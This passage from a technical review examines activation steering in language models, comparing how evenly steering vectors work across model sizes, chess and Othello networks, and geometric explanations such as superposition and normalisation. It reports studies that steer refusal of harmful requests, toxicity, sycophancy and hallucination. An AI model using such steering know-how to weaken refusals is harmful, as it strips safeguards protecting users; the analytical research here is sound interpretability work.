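$$\max_i a_i < \min_i b_i$$

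*Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) proves a similar result for diffusion language models, which refine a whole draft instead of writing from left to right. It adds that answers that already leaned towards the target lose coherence first. A strength chosen for the resistant prompts is too high for the easy ones. In such cases the two failures have the same cause, and choosing a strength for each prompt would fix both.

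It wouldn't help where $b_i$ is no larger than $a_i$, because the answer is then incoherent by the time the concept appears. Damage can also occur without the intended effect. Raj added random vectors that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the CAA vectors did, but they had almost no effect on the target behaviour.

By contrast, Heyman and Vandeputte show that a better vector can produce more of the target trait for the same loss of coherence. They adjusted the strength until coherence was 80 out of 100, then compared how strongly three language models showed traits such as sycophancy. A mean-difference vector at one layer scored between 46 and 75 out of 100, while trained fixed vectors at every layer scored between 96 and 99. Lost fluency therefore comes partly from mismatched strengths and partly from side effects that depend on the vector.

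Nothing in a legal-move test corresponds to a rambling answer. The test ends after one move, so damage can't accumulate, and an edit that is too strong produces an illegal move, just as one that is too weak does. The closest parallel in the chess studies is the skill vector that Karvonen applied at every character throughout whole games. Any accumulated damage there would have contributed to lost games, so it would have been hard to distinguish from the vector's intended effect on playing strength.

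## Comparisons of steering across model sizes

If scale explains why steering works less evenly in language models than in game models, steering should also become less even as language models grow. Several studies have compared models of different sizes, but they disagree even about whether larger models are harder to steer on average. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues call the earlier evidence contradictory. Most of these studies measured the average effect of steering or the damage to the output, and neither measure shows how much the effect varies between inputs.

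### Why chess and language models can't isolate scale

Llama 2 7B Chat has 280 times as many parameters as Karvonen's smaller chess network, but they differ in many other ways. The chess network learned from game records and only continues them. Llama 2 learned from general text, and its developers then trained it further to hold conversations and refuse some requests. The experiments also differ in the kind of target, the number of layers edited and the test.

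Let $U(N, T)$ be the unevenness of steering in a model with $N$ parameters, where $T$ stands for the training data, the target and the test. The gap between the two models has two parts:

$$U(7\text{B}, \text{language}) - U(25\text{M}, \text{chess}) = \big[U(7\text{B}, \text{language}) - U(25\text{M}, \text{language})\big] + \big[U(25\text{M}, \text{language}) - U(25\text{M}, \text{chess})\big]$$

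Only the first bracket is an effect of size. Separating it from the rest would require measuring how evenly steering works in a language model with 25 million parameters, which nobody seems to have done. Measuring it in a chess model with 7 billion parameters would also help, although size might matter more in one domain than in the other.

Karvonen's larger chess network has twice as many parameters as the smaller one, and editing it produced legal moves slightly more often (92.0% compared with 90.4%). This is the opposite of what the scale explanation predicts, but the difference is small and both figures are averages.

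### Llama 2 at three sizes

The best-known evidence that larger models are harder to steer comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They used CAA on the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each question contained a harmful request, such as one for help with stealing money, and two possible answers, a refusal and a compliant reply. They added or subtracted the refusal vector at each layer in turn and recorded how much the probability of the refusal changed.

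The largest change got smaller as the models got larger. Ali and colleagues fitted this curve, where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions and $y$ is the peak effect:

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

| Parameters | Exponential term | Peak effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.127 | 0.21 |
| 13 billion | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| 70 billion | About 0 | 0.08 |

Nearly all of the drop occurs between the smallest and middle models. The largest model has more than five times as many parameters as the middle one, but its peak effect is only about one percentage point lower.

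The formula deserves little weight. Ali and colleagues fitted its three adjustable numbers to three models, so it could match almost any effect that falls and then levels off. For models with fewer than about 2.3 billion parameters, it also predicts a change in probability of more than 1, which is impossible.

Ali and colleagues tested only refusal and say the result needs checking on other behaviours. Panickssery and colleagues published averages for seven behaviours, which allow a partial check. The average gap between the results of adding and subtracting the vector is 0.44 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.26 in the 13-billion-parameter one. The gap is smaller in the larger model for six behaviours and the same for survival instinct. So the drop between these two models isn't limited to refusal, although this check doesn't cover the largest model.

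Ali and colleagues suggest that a larger model does more computation after the vector is added, which overwhelms its effect. A simpler possibility is that the vector was too weak for the larger models. The researchers tested different layers but don't report testing different steering strengths, and a strength that suits one model may be too low for another.

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, varied the steering strength in Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On questions like those used to build the vectors, steering increased the share of matching answers at strengths between 0 and 2 for the smaller model and between 0 and 6 for the larger one. Both models reached about the same peak, and the larger model's curve looked like the smaller one's stretched over a wider range of strengths. A researcher who tested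 both models only at strength 1 could easily have concluded that the larger one was less steerable.

### Choosing comparable strengths and layers

Comparing models at the same raw steering strength can also make larger models look easier to steer. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) showed this with vectors for concepts such as Paris. They first steered every model at the same raw strength and relative layer and measured the probability of a single token. In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect grew steadily with size.

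But the push was not the same in each model. The vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the residual stream, with no consistent relationship to model size. Wu, Zhao and Chen therefore rescaled it:

$$x' = x + c\,\lVert x \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $\lVert x \rVert$ is the length of the residual stream, and $c$ is the length of the push as a fraction of $\lVert x \rVert$. They also chose the layer and $c$ separately for each model, using some of their 24 concepts to choose and the others to test. For their main measure, they paired each concept with another, such as Paris with Tokyo, and compared the log probabilities of words related to the first, such as "Eiffel", with those of words related to the second.

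| Qwen3 model | Average effect, in log probability | Concepts that passed every control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 9.4 | 71% |
| 1.7 billion | 17.2 | 100% |
| 4 billion | 6.9 | 79% |
| 8 billion | 13.2 | 79% |
| 14 billion | 13.1 | 75% |

To pass, a concept's vector had to favour that concept, the paired concept's vector had to have the opposite effect, and random vectors had to have neither effect.

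The average effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. Wu, Zhao and Chen conclude that the trend is not detectable, but warn that the test could have missed a moderate one.

The uncertainty is probably larger than that interval suggests. The interval comes from resampling the concepts, which treats the five models as fixed. Neighbouring models differ by as much as 10 units, much more than any trend would produce in one doubling of model size. Treating the models as a sample, a simple regression on the five averages in the table gives an interval of roughly −3.7 to 4.3 per doubling. The results are therefore compatible with either a large rise or a large fall.

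The choice of layer also mattered. Steering worked best about 80% of the way through the layers in all five models. When Wu, Zhao and Chen steered every model two thirds of the way through, with $c = 1$, the pass rates from smallest to largest were 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%. These figures alone don't show that steering breaks down in larger models, because two thirds was too early for all five.

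They also tested models from other families with up to 72 billion parameters. Steering had a clear effect in every model, but the search covered fewer layers and strengths in the largest ones, so those results aren't directly comparable. In three smaller Llama models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the average effects of steering were 11.0, 13.1 and 11.0.

Steering strengths may not be fully comparable across models even after rescaling. Wu, Zhao and Chen point out that a steering vector of the same relative length can have a different functional effect in another model.

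### The Pythia series

The Qwen3 models come from separate training runs, which may differ in more than size. The Pythia models are better for comparing sizes because the research group EleutherAI trained them on the same text in the same order. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested five Pythia models on 23 pairs of simple alternatives, such as Europe and Asia or hot and cold. For each pair, Billa made a mean-difference vector and measured how much it raised the probability of the target word.

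| Pythia model | Average rise in probability | Pairs classed as steerable |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 0.011 | 5 of 23 |
| 410 million | 0.038 | 6 of 23 |
| 1 billion | 0.022 | 7 of 23 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.030 | 9 of 23 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.037 | 9 of 23 |

Billa reports that the average effect grows by a factor of about 3.4 with model size and levels off after 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest and largest models do differ by about that factor, but the second-smallest model has the highest average. Without the smallest model, there is no clear trend in the average effect.

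The number of steerable pairs rises more smoothly, but Billa classes a pair as steerable if the model's intermediate activations line up with its output closely enough to pass a threshold, whether or not steering succeeds. This measure correlates with the effect of steering, but less closely in the smallest model (0.42) than in the largest (0.86).

The smallest Pythia model is the closest in size to the game networks, with about three times as many parameters as Karvonen's larger chess network. Its average steering effect is the lowest in the series, so being small doesn't seem to be enough to make a model easy to steer. The effect is probably low partly because the model hasn't learned some of the distinctions well. The poorly trained Othello network may have failed for a similar reason.

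### Newer models and other steering methods

Some results suggest that larger models respond better to steering. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a nonlinear classifier to find a direction at every layer and adds all of these directions at once. In a later paper on the method, the researchers reported that newer and larger models were more steerable, according to UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements*. Newer models usually also differ in their training data and methods, so this finding doesn't isolate the effect of size.

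In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), ordinary linear steering had an average accuracy across 11 tasks of 51.3% on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 73.8% on one with 8 billion and 74.4% on one with 70 billion. Almost all the improvement was between the two smaller models, and the smallest is from a different Llama release than the other two.

Scores like these can rise just because a larger model writes better answers. In Heyman and Vandeputte's AxBench results, the trained fixed vectors scored higher on the larger Gemma 2 model, but prompting improved more, so the vectors went from slightly better than prompting to slightly worse.

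Deshpande and colleagues found that steering worked better on the smaller of two OLMo 2 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. They steered both models towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and answers that contradict a source text. They made the vectors in four ways, including CAA and the method of Beaglehole and colleagues, and added them at every layer. Their score combined the strength of the concept with the coherence and variety of the text. The smaller model scored significantly higher in eight of the 16 combinations of concept and method, and the larger model in two.

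This comparison usefully stays within one model family, but it includes only two models. Deshpande and colleagues used the same range of strengths for both, so some of the difference may come from the same strength changing one model's activations more than the other's. They limit their conclusion to these OLMo models.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey, covering up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It doesn't test CAA, but it does test two closely related methods, function vectors and task vectors. A function vector is made by averaging the output of each selected attention head while the model reads examples of a task, then summing the averages. Researchers add this vector to the residual stream. With a task vector, they instead replace the residual stream at one layer with activations from a prompt that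 contains examples. Both methods are meant to make the model perform a task, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital, without examples in the prompt.

Da Silva and colleagues compared each model's accuracy under steering with its accuracy when given five examples. With the usual settings, function vectors reached 90% of the five-example accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. A search over more settings raised this share to 52%, while the share for task vectors was 35%. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters, and less consistently in smaller ones.

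Function vectors showed almost no pattern across models. None of the design features compared, including number of layers and width, explained the failures. The models differ in training data as well as size, which could hide an effect of size, but any such effect isn't strong enough to stand out.

### Damage to the output

Model size may also affect how much steering a model tolerates before its answers become incoherent. Hao and colleagues tested their two Llama 3 models on new questions that resembled real requests. As steering strength increased, the smaller model's answers lost coherence much faster. This fits the multiple-choice results, where a wider range of strengths worked for the larger model.

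On these new questions, however, steering had no obvious effect on the intended behaviour in either model. The larger model remained coherent but didn't express the trait. The unsteered 70-billion-parameter model also served as the judge, and it might favour text like its own.

Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant to damage from steering. Their evidence supports this for the coherence of free text, but not for general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. With vectors built from 89 examples and added at strength 2, the smaller model scored 3.7% higher on MMLU than without steering, while the larger one scored 8.4% lower.

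A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, describes a narrower working range for steering in larger models. The experiment asked Google's Gemma 3 models what type of bird a caracara is. The steering vector, taken from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" in a single sentence, was meant to make the models answer "owl" instead of the correct answer, "falcon". The experiment also used five simple programming questions to measure the damage from steering.

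The smaller models gave the wrong answer at steering strengths that left some of their programming ability intact, but the larger ones became incoherent before they called the bird an owl. On two more questions, tested only on the three smaller models, this range of strengths also narrowed as model size increased, although the models were easier to steer on one of them, about planets, than on the other questions.

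According to the post, making a model state a false fact may be unusually difficult. Larger models probably have stronger and more redundant mechanisms for recalling facts, so the vector has more to overcome. That could explain why the range narrowed here but widened in Hao and colleagues' experiments, which used multiple-choice questions about traits and opinions. A fairer comparison would use facts that all the models know equally well.

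One commenter also objected that this was the simplest kind of steering and that better vectors might work in larger models. Another recommended steering at more layers and using a wider range of questions, and reported no clear limit with a different method on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. That method uses the structure of the model's weights, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary steering vector would have worked. The author agreed that the question needs more rigorous tests.

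### Recovery during an answer

A model can also return to the original question while the vector is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* by steering models towards topics unrelated to the prompt. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate probabilities while a vector pushed it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The new explanation was mostly about probability but included a stray reference to optics.

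One study tested five models with 38 prompts and thousands of vectors taken from SAE features. It adjusted the strength of each vector until the first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100, to avoid comparing models at one arbitrary raw strength. It used Claude 4.5 Haiku to detect explicit restarts and score each attempt. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of replies and improved its answer in 3.8%. The other models, Llama 3.1 8B and the Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, improved after a restart in less than 1%. No model restarted in the 7,892 replies without steering.

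McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether the difference comes from size, architecture or training. The two Llama models come from different releases, and the researchers steered the larger one at a relatively earlier layer because that gave better results. Recovery was rare in all three Gemma models, even though the largest has more than 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so a smaller model that drifted back to the topic without comment wouldn't have been counted as recovering.

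Much of the recovery seems to come from the model reading its own off-topic text. McKenzie and colleagues took the beginnings of steered, off-topic replies and let Llama 3.3 70B continue them without steering. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In the matching test with steering, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and only about half of those restarts improved the answer.

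That doesn't fully explain how the model stays on topic afterwards. In 447 recovered replies, the text after the restart scored 54.5 for relevance. The score was 30.4 when the model instead continued, with the vector active, from an equally long passage of unsteered, on-topic text, and 8.7 with no such passage. The wording of the correction may help the model more than ordinary on-topic text does, or the restart may activate some internal resistance. Setting 26 SAE features associated with recovery to zero reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%.

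Recovery makes steering less even, because a vector has a lasting effect on some replies and not on others. Recovery also depends on the prompt, as successful recoveries rose to 14.8% when the prompt told the model to get back on track if it went off topic. Without that instruction, successful recoveries are too rare to explain much of the variation in free text, at least if most of them are explicit restarts. They can't explain reversals in multiple-choice tests, because those tests end before the model has written anything it could correct.

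### The spread over inputs

A weaker average effect doesn't have to mean more reversals. Suppose the effects on individual inputs follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The share of inputs that move the wrong way is then

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are equal, 16% of inputs move the wrong way. Between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, the peak effect that Ali and colleagues fitted falls by 56%. If the average fell by that much and the standard deviation stayed the same, the share would rise to 33%. But if the larger model simply received a weaker push, and every effect shrank in proportion, the share would remain 16%. The average alone can't distinguish these cases.

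None of these studies reports the distribution of steering effects over individual inputs at several sizes of the same family. The variation they do report is mostly over something else:

| Study | Models compared | Variation reported over |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Layers |
| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion | Behaviours |
| Wu, Zhao and Chen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion, and others | Concepts |
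| Billa | Pythia, 160 million to 6.9 billion | Concepts |
| Deshpande and colleagues | OLMo 2, 7 and 32 billion | Concepts and methods |
| Da Silva and colleagues | 14 families, 1.5 to 70 billion | Tasks |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama 3 and Gemma 2, 2 to 70 billion | Replies, for explicit recovery only |

Hao and colleagues found that the peak effect varied slightly less across behaviours in the larger model, with a standard deviation of 9.47 percentage points compared with 10.11 in the smaller one, and they take this as a sign that the larger model is more robust. With only about ten behaviours, such a small difference could easily be chance. It also wouldn't show whether a vector for one behaviour worked more evenly across questions.

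McKenzie and colleagues count the individual replies that contain a restart, but the count doesn't show how closely the other replies followed the vector. Tan and colleagues measured steerability on every question and found that it depended more on the dataset than on the model, but their two models come from different families.

A direct test would take fairly little compute. Researchers could measure the slope for each question in each of the five Qwen3 models, setting the steering strength relative to the norm of the residual stream and choosing the layer on separate questions. With 500 test questions and seven strengths, this would take 17,500 short runs per behaviour. The smallest models might struggle with lettered answers, so researchers would also need to check that each model could do the task without steering. Otherwise, a change in the share of reversals might only mean that some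 models were guessing.

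## Superposition and other geometric explanations

Superposition could make steering uneven in a model of any size if it packs enough features into the same space. Overlapping directions explain why steering has side effects, but not yet why the effects vary between prompts.

### From crowded directions to side effects

Language models have more features than dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of over 128,000 tokens, each with its own output direction. Features for topics, tones and traits add to that number. At most 4,096 directions can be mutually perpendicular, so some must overlap.

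The size of a side effect follows from the overlap. Let $v$ and $w$ be directions of length 1 for two features, with a cosine of 0.3 between them. Steering along $v$ at strength 5 changes the reading along $w$ by

$$w \cdot (5v) = 5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$$

A cosine of 0.3 is large for two unrelated features. *From States to Dynamics* reports that random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035. At that value, the side effect would be about 0.18.

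Features may also overlap because they are related, and more dimensions wouldn't remove that kind of overlap. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls such overlap structural interference, as opposed to incidental interference. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) argues that researchers have blamed side effects mostly on random crowding, when some may reflect real connections in meaning. If a sycophancy vector also makes a model more enthusiastic, that may be because flattery is usually enthusiastic.

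### Why overlap alone doesn't cause variation

Suppose that everything after the point of steering were linear, so that a single matrix $W$ turned the residual stream into logits. Then

$$W(x + \alpha v) = Wx + \alpha Wv$$

so steering would shift each logit by the same amount on every prompt, side effects included. Overlap by itself therefore predicts a constant side effect and no variation.

Even a linear network would produce reversals on a multiple-choice test with shuffled letters. A vector that only promoted "A" would help on half the questions and hurt on the other half, so its average effect would be zero. A vector that raises the average score on a balanced test must therefore work through the nonlinear parts of the network, which connect the behaviour to the right letter and can also make the vector's effect vary between questions.

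One nonlinear part is normalisation. Many language models rescale the stream to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward part, usually with a function called RMSNorm. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that this keeps each activation's direction but rescales activations of different lengths by different amounts. A push of length 5 at right angles to the stream accounts for 45% of the normalised vector's length if the stream has length 10, but only 10% if the stream has length 50.

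Normalisation can even reverse a side effect. For a small push along $v$, the normalised reading along $w$ changes in proportion to

$$\frac{w \cdot v - \cos(w, x)\cos(v, x)}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

With an overlap of 0.3, the reading rises if $x$ is perpendicular to both directions. If $x$ has a cosine of 0.6 with each of them, the numerator is $0.3 - 0.36 = -0.06$, and the reading falls. It falls because the push also makes everything else in the stream relatively smaller, and here that effect is larger than the effect of the overlap. The reading along $v$ itself can't fall, because its numerator is $1 - \cos^2(v, x)$, which is never negative.

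Normalisation affects steering in practice. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that steering vectors for a Qwen mathematics model worked worse at layers 23 and 24 than at neighbouring layers. Adding a vector just after the next layer's normalisation, instead of before it, removed most of the difference. These results are averages, so they don't show how much normalisation contributes to variation between inputs.

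The feed-forward layers are another source of variation. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives an approximation for the change that a small push causes in a layer's output:

$$\Delta y \approx A(n(x))\, J(x)\, \alpha v$$

Here $n$ is the normalisation, and the matrices $J$ and $A$, which both depend on $x$, describe how sensitive the normalisation and the feed-forward layer are. In Llama models, each unit of the feed-forward layer multiplies two numbers that it computes from the stream. If a push raises one of them, the unit's output rises on prompts where the other is positive and falls where it is negative.

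Attention is also nonlinear. A steering vector can redirect it when two tokens have similar attention scores, but has little effect when one token's score is much higher. Inputs can also start at different distances from a change in output. A shift of 2 logits changes the answer if the model was 1 logit away from switching, but not if it was 5 away. This makes success uneven across inputs when it is measured by a legality test or a judge's labels, even in a linear network, but it can't reverse an effect measured in logits.

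Much of the variation probably arises late in the network. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added vectors for simple word tasks at one layer and subtracted them at a later one. In all 14 cases, the subtraction removed the task-specific effect unless it came late. Much of the effect survived only when the subtraction came at block 22 to 24 or later in a Qwen model, and at block 18 to 25 or later in a Llama model. Until then, the network seems to carry the vector along without converting it into anything that remains after the subtraction. Vectors for broader traits may behave differently.

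Superposition therefore makes steering uneven only in combination with these nonlinear parts, which can also make it uneven on their own. For example, a gated unit can reverse the effect of steering along a direction that overlaps with no other feature's direction. Showing that a model's features overlap therefore doesn't show that the overlap causes the uneven steering.

### Measured side effects

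If overlap drives side effects, the cosine between two steering vectors should predict how much steering with one changes the behaviour the other targets. Ong, Sim and colleagues tested this in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), using two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B. They built mean-difference vectors for behaviours such as thoroughness, steered with each vector that worked, and had another model rate the answers on 67 behaviours.

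Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. But the cosine between the vectors explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several similarity measures explained 23%. Random vectors changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points. Since a random vector overlaps slightly with many features, this suggests that small accidental overlaps have little effect.

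Side effects also differed depending on which behaviour in a pair was steered, whereas the cosine similarity between two vectors is the same in either order. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. A linear network could also produce this asymmetry if a behaviour depends on activations along a different direction from the one used to steer it. The result counts against cosine similarity as a predictor of side effects, but doesn't by itself show that nonlinearity is responsible.

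A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variance in side effects, so steering towards quite different behaviours often moved answers along the same scale. This looks more like structural interference than random crowding. All these figures are averages over prompts, so they don't show whether a side effect varied from one prompt to another.

### Counting directions in the game networks

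Comparing chess and Othello models gives a rough test of crowding. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied OthelloGPT and Karvonen's smaller chess network, which has the same architecture but far more to represent.

In 512 dimensions, the Othello probe's directions could all be perpendicular, but the chess probe's couldn't, because there are more than 512 of them. A chess probe with 13 outputs for each of 64 squares has 832 directions. One per square is redundant, because adding the same amount to all 13 of a square's outputs leaves the probabilities unchanged. That leaves 768, which matches Karvonen and colleagues' count of piece and square combinations. The Othello probe has 192 directions, or 128 without the redundant ones.

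Yet the chess edits mostly work, though apparently somewhat less reliably than the Othello ones. Superposition predicts a difference in this direction, but the tests and the games also differ, and they may explain it instead. The chess network that Davis and colleagues edited has 768 dimensions, so it has room for at most 768 perpendicular directions. Their edits still varied widely in how well they worked, so the extra room had no obvious benefit.

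It is possible to work out how much overlap this crowding forces. If $n$ directions of length 1 share $d$ dimensions, and $n$ is larger than $d$, the squared cosines between one direction and all the others must add up to at least

$$\frac{n}{d} - 1$$

on average. For a push of strength 1, this is also the minimum for the sum of the squared side effects. Dividing by $n - 1$ and taking the square root gives the minimum for a typical overlap (strictly, its root mean square).

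| Directions | Number | Dimensions | Typical overlap, at least | Sum of squared side effects, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello squares | 128 | 512 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess squares | 768 | 512 | 0.026 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B output tokens | 128,000 | 4,096 | 0.015 | 30 |

The forced overlap between two typical directions is smaller in Llama than in the chess network because Llama has more dimensions. But a push in Llama affects so many more directions that the total disturbance is at least 60 times as large. Crowding in language models therefore causes many tiny side effects, which could still add up if a later layer reads many of the affected features together.

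The chess network also represents player strength, threats and its place in the game record, so it has more than 768 features. It may still use fewer than 768 independent directions, since networks reuse structure. Lee and colleagues split each of OthelloGPT's 192 probe directions into a part for the square and a part for its contents. With 52 dimensions for squares and 2 for contents, their probe uses only 104 numbers from the stream and still classifies 99% of squares correctly. Chawla and colleagues found that a network trained on standard Othello and a close variant used almost the same board directions for both, with a cosine of about 0.95 in early and late layers, so the second game doubled the number of board properties without needing twice as many dimensions.

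The count also doesn't reflect how many features are active at once. A chess board never has more than 32 pieces, so at most 32 of the 768 combinations are present in any position. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, such sparsity keeps interference manageable on ordinary inputs. The number of features active at once in a language model is unknown.

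Directions can also overlap when a model has enough dimensions to keep them apart. When Li and colleagues plotted the weights of their Othello probes, the weights for neighbouring squares lay close together, in a shape that resembled the board. They suggest that correlations between neighbouring squares may explain this. Overlap of this kind may also have contributed to the blurred pawns after Karvonen's edit.

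Regardless of crowding, OthelloGPT may be easy to edit because it holds only one linear copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the two independent probe directions for each square from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is no better than guessing. The network therefore has no second linear copy at that layer, so an edit along those directions affects everything a linear probe can find about the square. Language models seem to differ, since Braun's vectors from different kinds of prompt steered about equally well despite pointing in quite different directions.

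### Agreement and separation

Crowding is hard to measure in a language model because nobody has a full list of its features. Researchers have instead searched the activations used to compute the vector for signs of uneven steering. Braun and colleagues tested two such signs on 36 multiple-choice datasets.

Directional agreement is the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual differences that go into it. If every pair of answers differs in the same direction, agreement is 1. Separability measures how far apart the matching and non-matching activations lie along the steering vector:

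$$d' = \frac{|\mu^+ - \mu^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the averages of the two sets of activations along the vector, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. Datasets that scored higher on either measure had larger average effects and fewer questions where the effect went the wrong way. The two sets formed separate clusters for the most steerable behaviours and overlapped for the least steerable ones.

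Even good steering vectors match individual pairs only loosely. Braun found that a typical difference within a pair was about twice as long as the steering vector in the datasets that steered best, and more than four times as long in the worst. The differences within a dataset have fairly similar lengths. If they were all equally long, their average cosine with the steering vector would equal the vector's length divided by theirs. That would be about 0.5 (an angle of about 60°) in the best datasets and below 0.25 (more than 75°) in the worst. The lengths varied by similar amounts in both groups, so Braun attributes the worse steering to inconsistent directions rather than inconsistent lengths.

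*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extended the comparison to 38 datasets and six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It used a related measure of separation, the signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance of the two sets of activations. Depending on the model, this ratio had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with the average slope, compared with 0.63 to 0.82 for directional agreement. Across all six models, the ratio's correlation was 0.76, so it accounts for 58% of the variance in average slope.

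The same study tested whether these measures reflect superposition. It built a CAA vector from artificial activations that combined a known target direction with other randomly selected features. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the vector matched the true direction, −0.33 with the number of other active features, and −0.01 with the largest overlap between features. Recovering the right direction, rather than having little overlap, therefore seems to predict good steering. But the setup had no later layers, so it couldn't test whether overlap makes them respond unevenly.

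Directional agreement may accompany steerability without causing it. In Braun's experiments, adding an instruction or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely, but steering didn't become more reliable. Braun acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and that agreement and steerability may both result from a coherent linear representation of the behaviour in the model.

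Braun also reports that other linear classifiers fully separated the two sets even in less steerable datasets. This is weak evidence that a better direction exists, because some flat boundary will nearly always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels.

Othello shows how a badly chosen direction could cause reversals without any crowding. A disc's color is well defined, but the network represents whether the disc belongs to the player to move. The "mine" vectors that Nanda and colleagues used therefore stand for black on black's turns and white on white's. If a researcher always added the "mine" vector to turn a disc black, it would work on half of the turns and do the opposite on the other half. The mean difference in activations between black and white discs would nearly cancel out over all turns.

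### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* by Gao, Zhang and colleagues argues that even a well-made steering vector's effect would vary between prompts. It still assumes that concepts are directions, but drops the assumption that independent concepts are perpendicular.

In this hypothesis, each prompt has a central axis, which is the difference between the model's ordinary representation and one that would express the target concept fluently. This difference is the sum of contributions from many overlapping concepts, including the target. Each contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts must cancel out because the sum lies on the axis.

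A shared steering vector never matches a prompt's axis exactly, and its off-axis part also affects the result. The researchers summarise the sideways variation with two dimensions, called the normal plane. One comes from the target concept's sideways part and the other from the main sideways direction of the remaining concepts. A steering vector's phase is the direction in which it deviates from the axis within this plane. If the deviation favours the target more than all the other concepts combined, the vector is in a sensitive sector and the concept appears early. Otherwise, the concept appears late or not at all. A vector's effect can therefore vary between prompts, and two vectors at the same angle to a prompt's axis can affect that prompt differently.

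The researchers prove that the size of the deviation is predictable from the steering vector and the axis, but the sensitive sector isn't. With more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis. For example, three equally long vectors in a plane, 120° apart, add up to zero, so one unit of the first concept alone gives the same total as two units of the first plus one of each of the others. The sector depends on the mixture, which can't be recovered from the total.

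This result rules out a reliable prediction from the axis and the steering vector alone, but the full activation or a trial at low strength might provide more information. The hypothesis also avoids the linear counterargument by assuming a rule for sensitive sectors that acts as a threshold dependent on the prompt. The researchers don't derive that rule from normalisation, attention or any other part of the network.

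They tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat, and later in Qwen2.5 14B. In one experiment they shrank the part of the steering vector that was off each prompt's axis. The concept then appeared only at higher steering strengths, and the text stayed coherent for longer. The off-axis part therefore affects the output, and it seems to promote both the concept and the loss of coherence.

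To map the cylinder itself, they optimised a series of vectors of increasing length for each prompt in Gemma 2B. Three directions captured 95% of the variance among these vectors, with 79% along the first. This is weaker support than it looks, because every vector in a series started as a rescaled copy of the same difference, which would produce a dominant direction anyway. A comparison with randomly oriented cylinders is more informative. Here, loss measures how far the output is from the target, with lower values being better:

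| Range of the average loss | Optimised cylinder | Random cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| Along the axis | 6.05 | 1.59 |
| Across phases | 0.51 | 0.07 |

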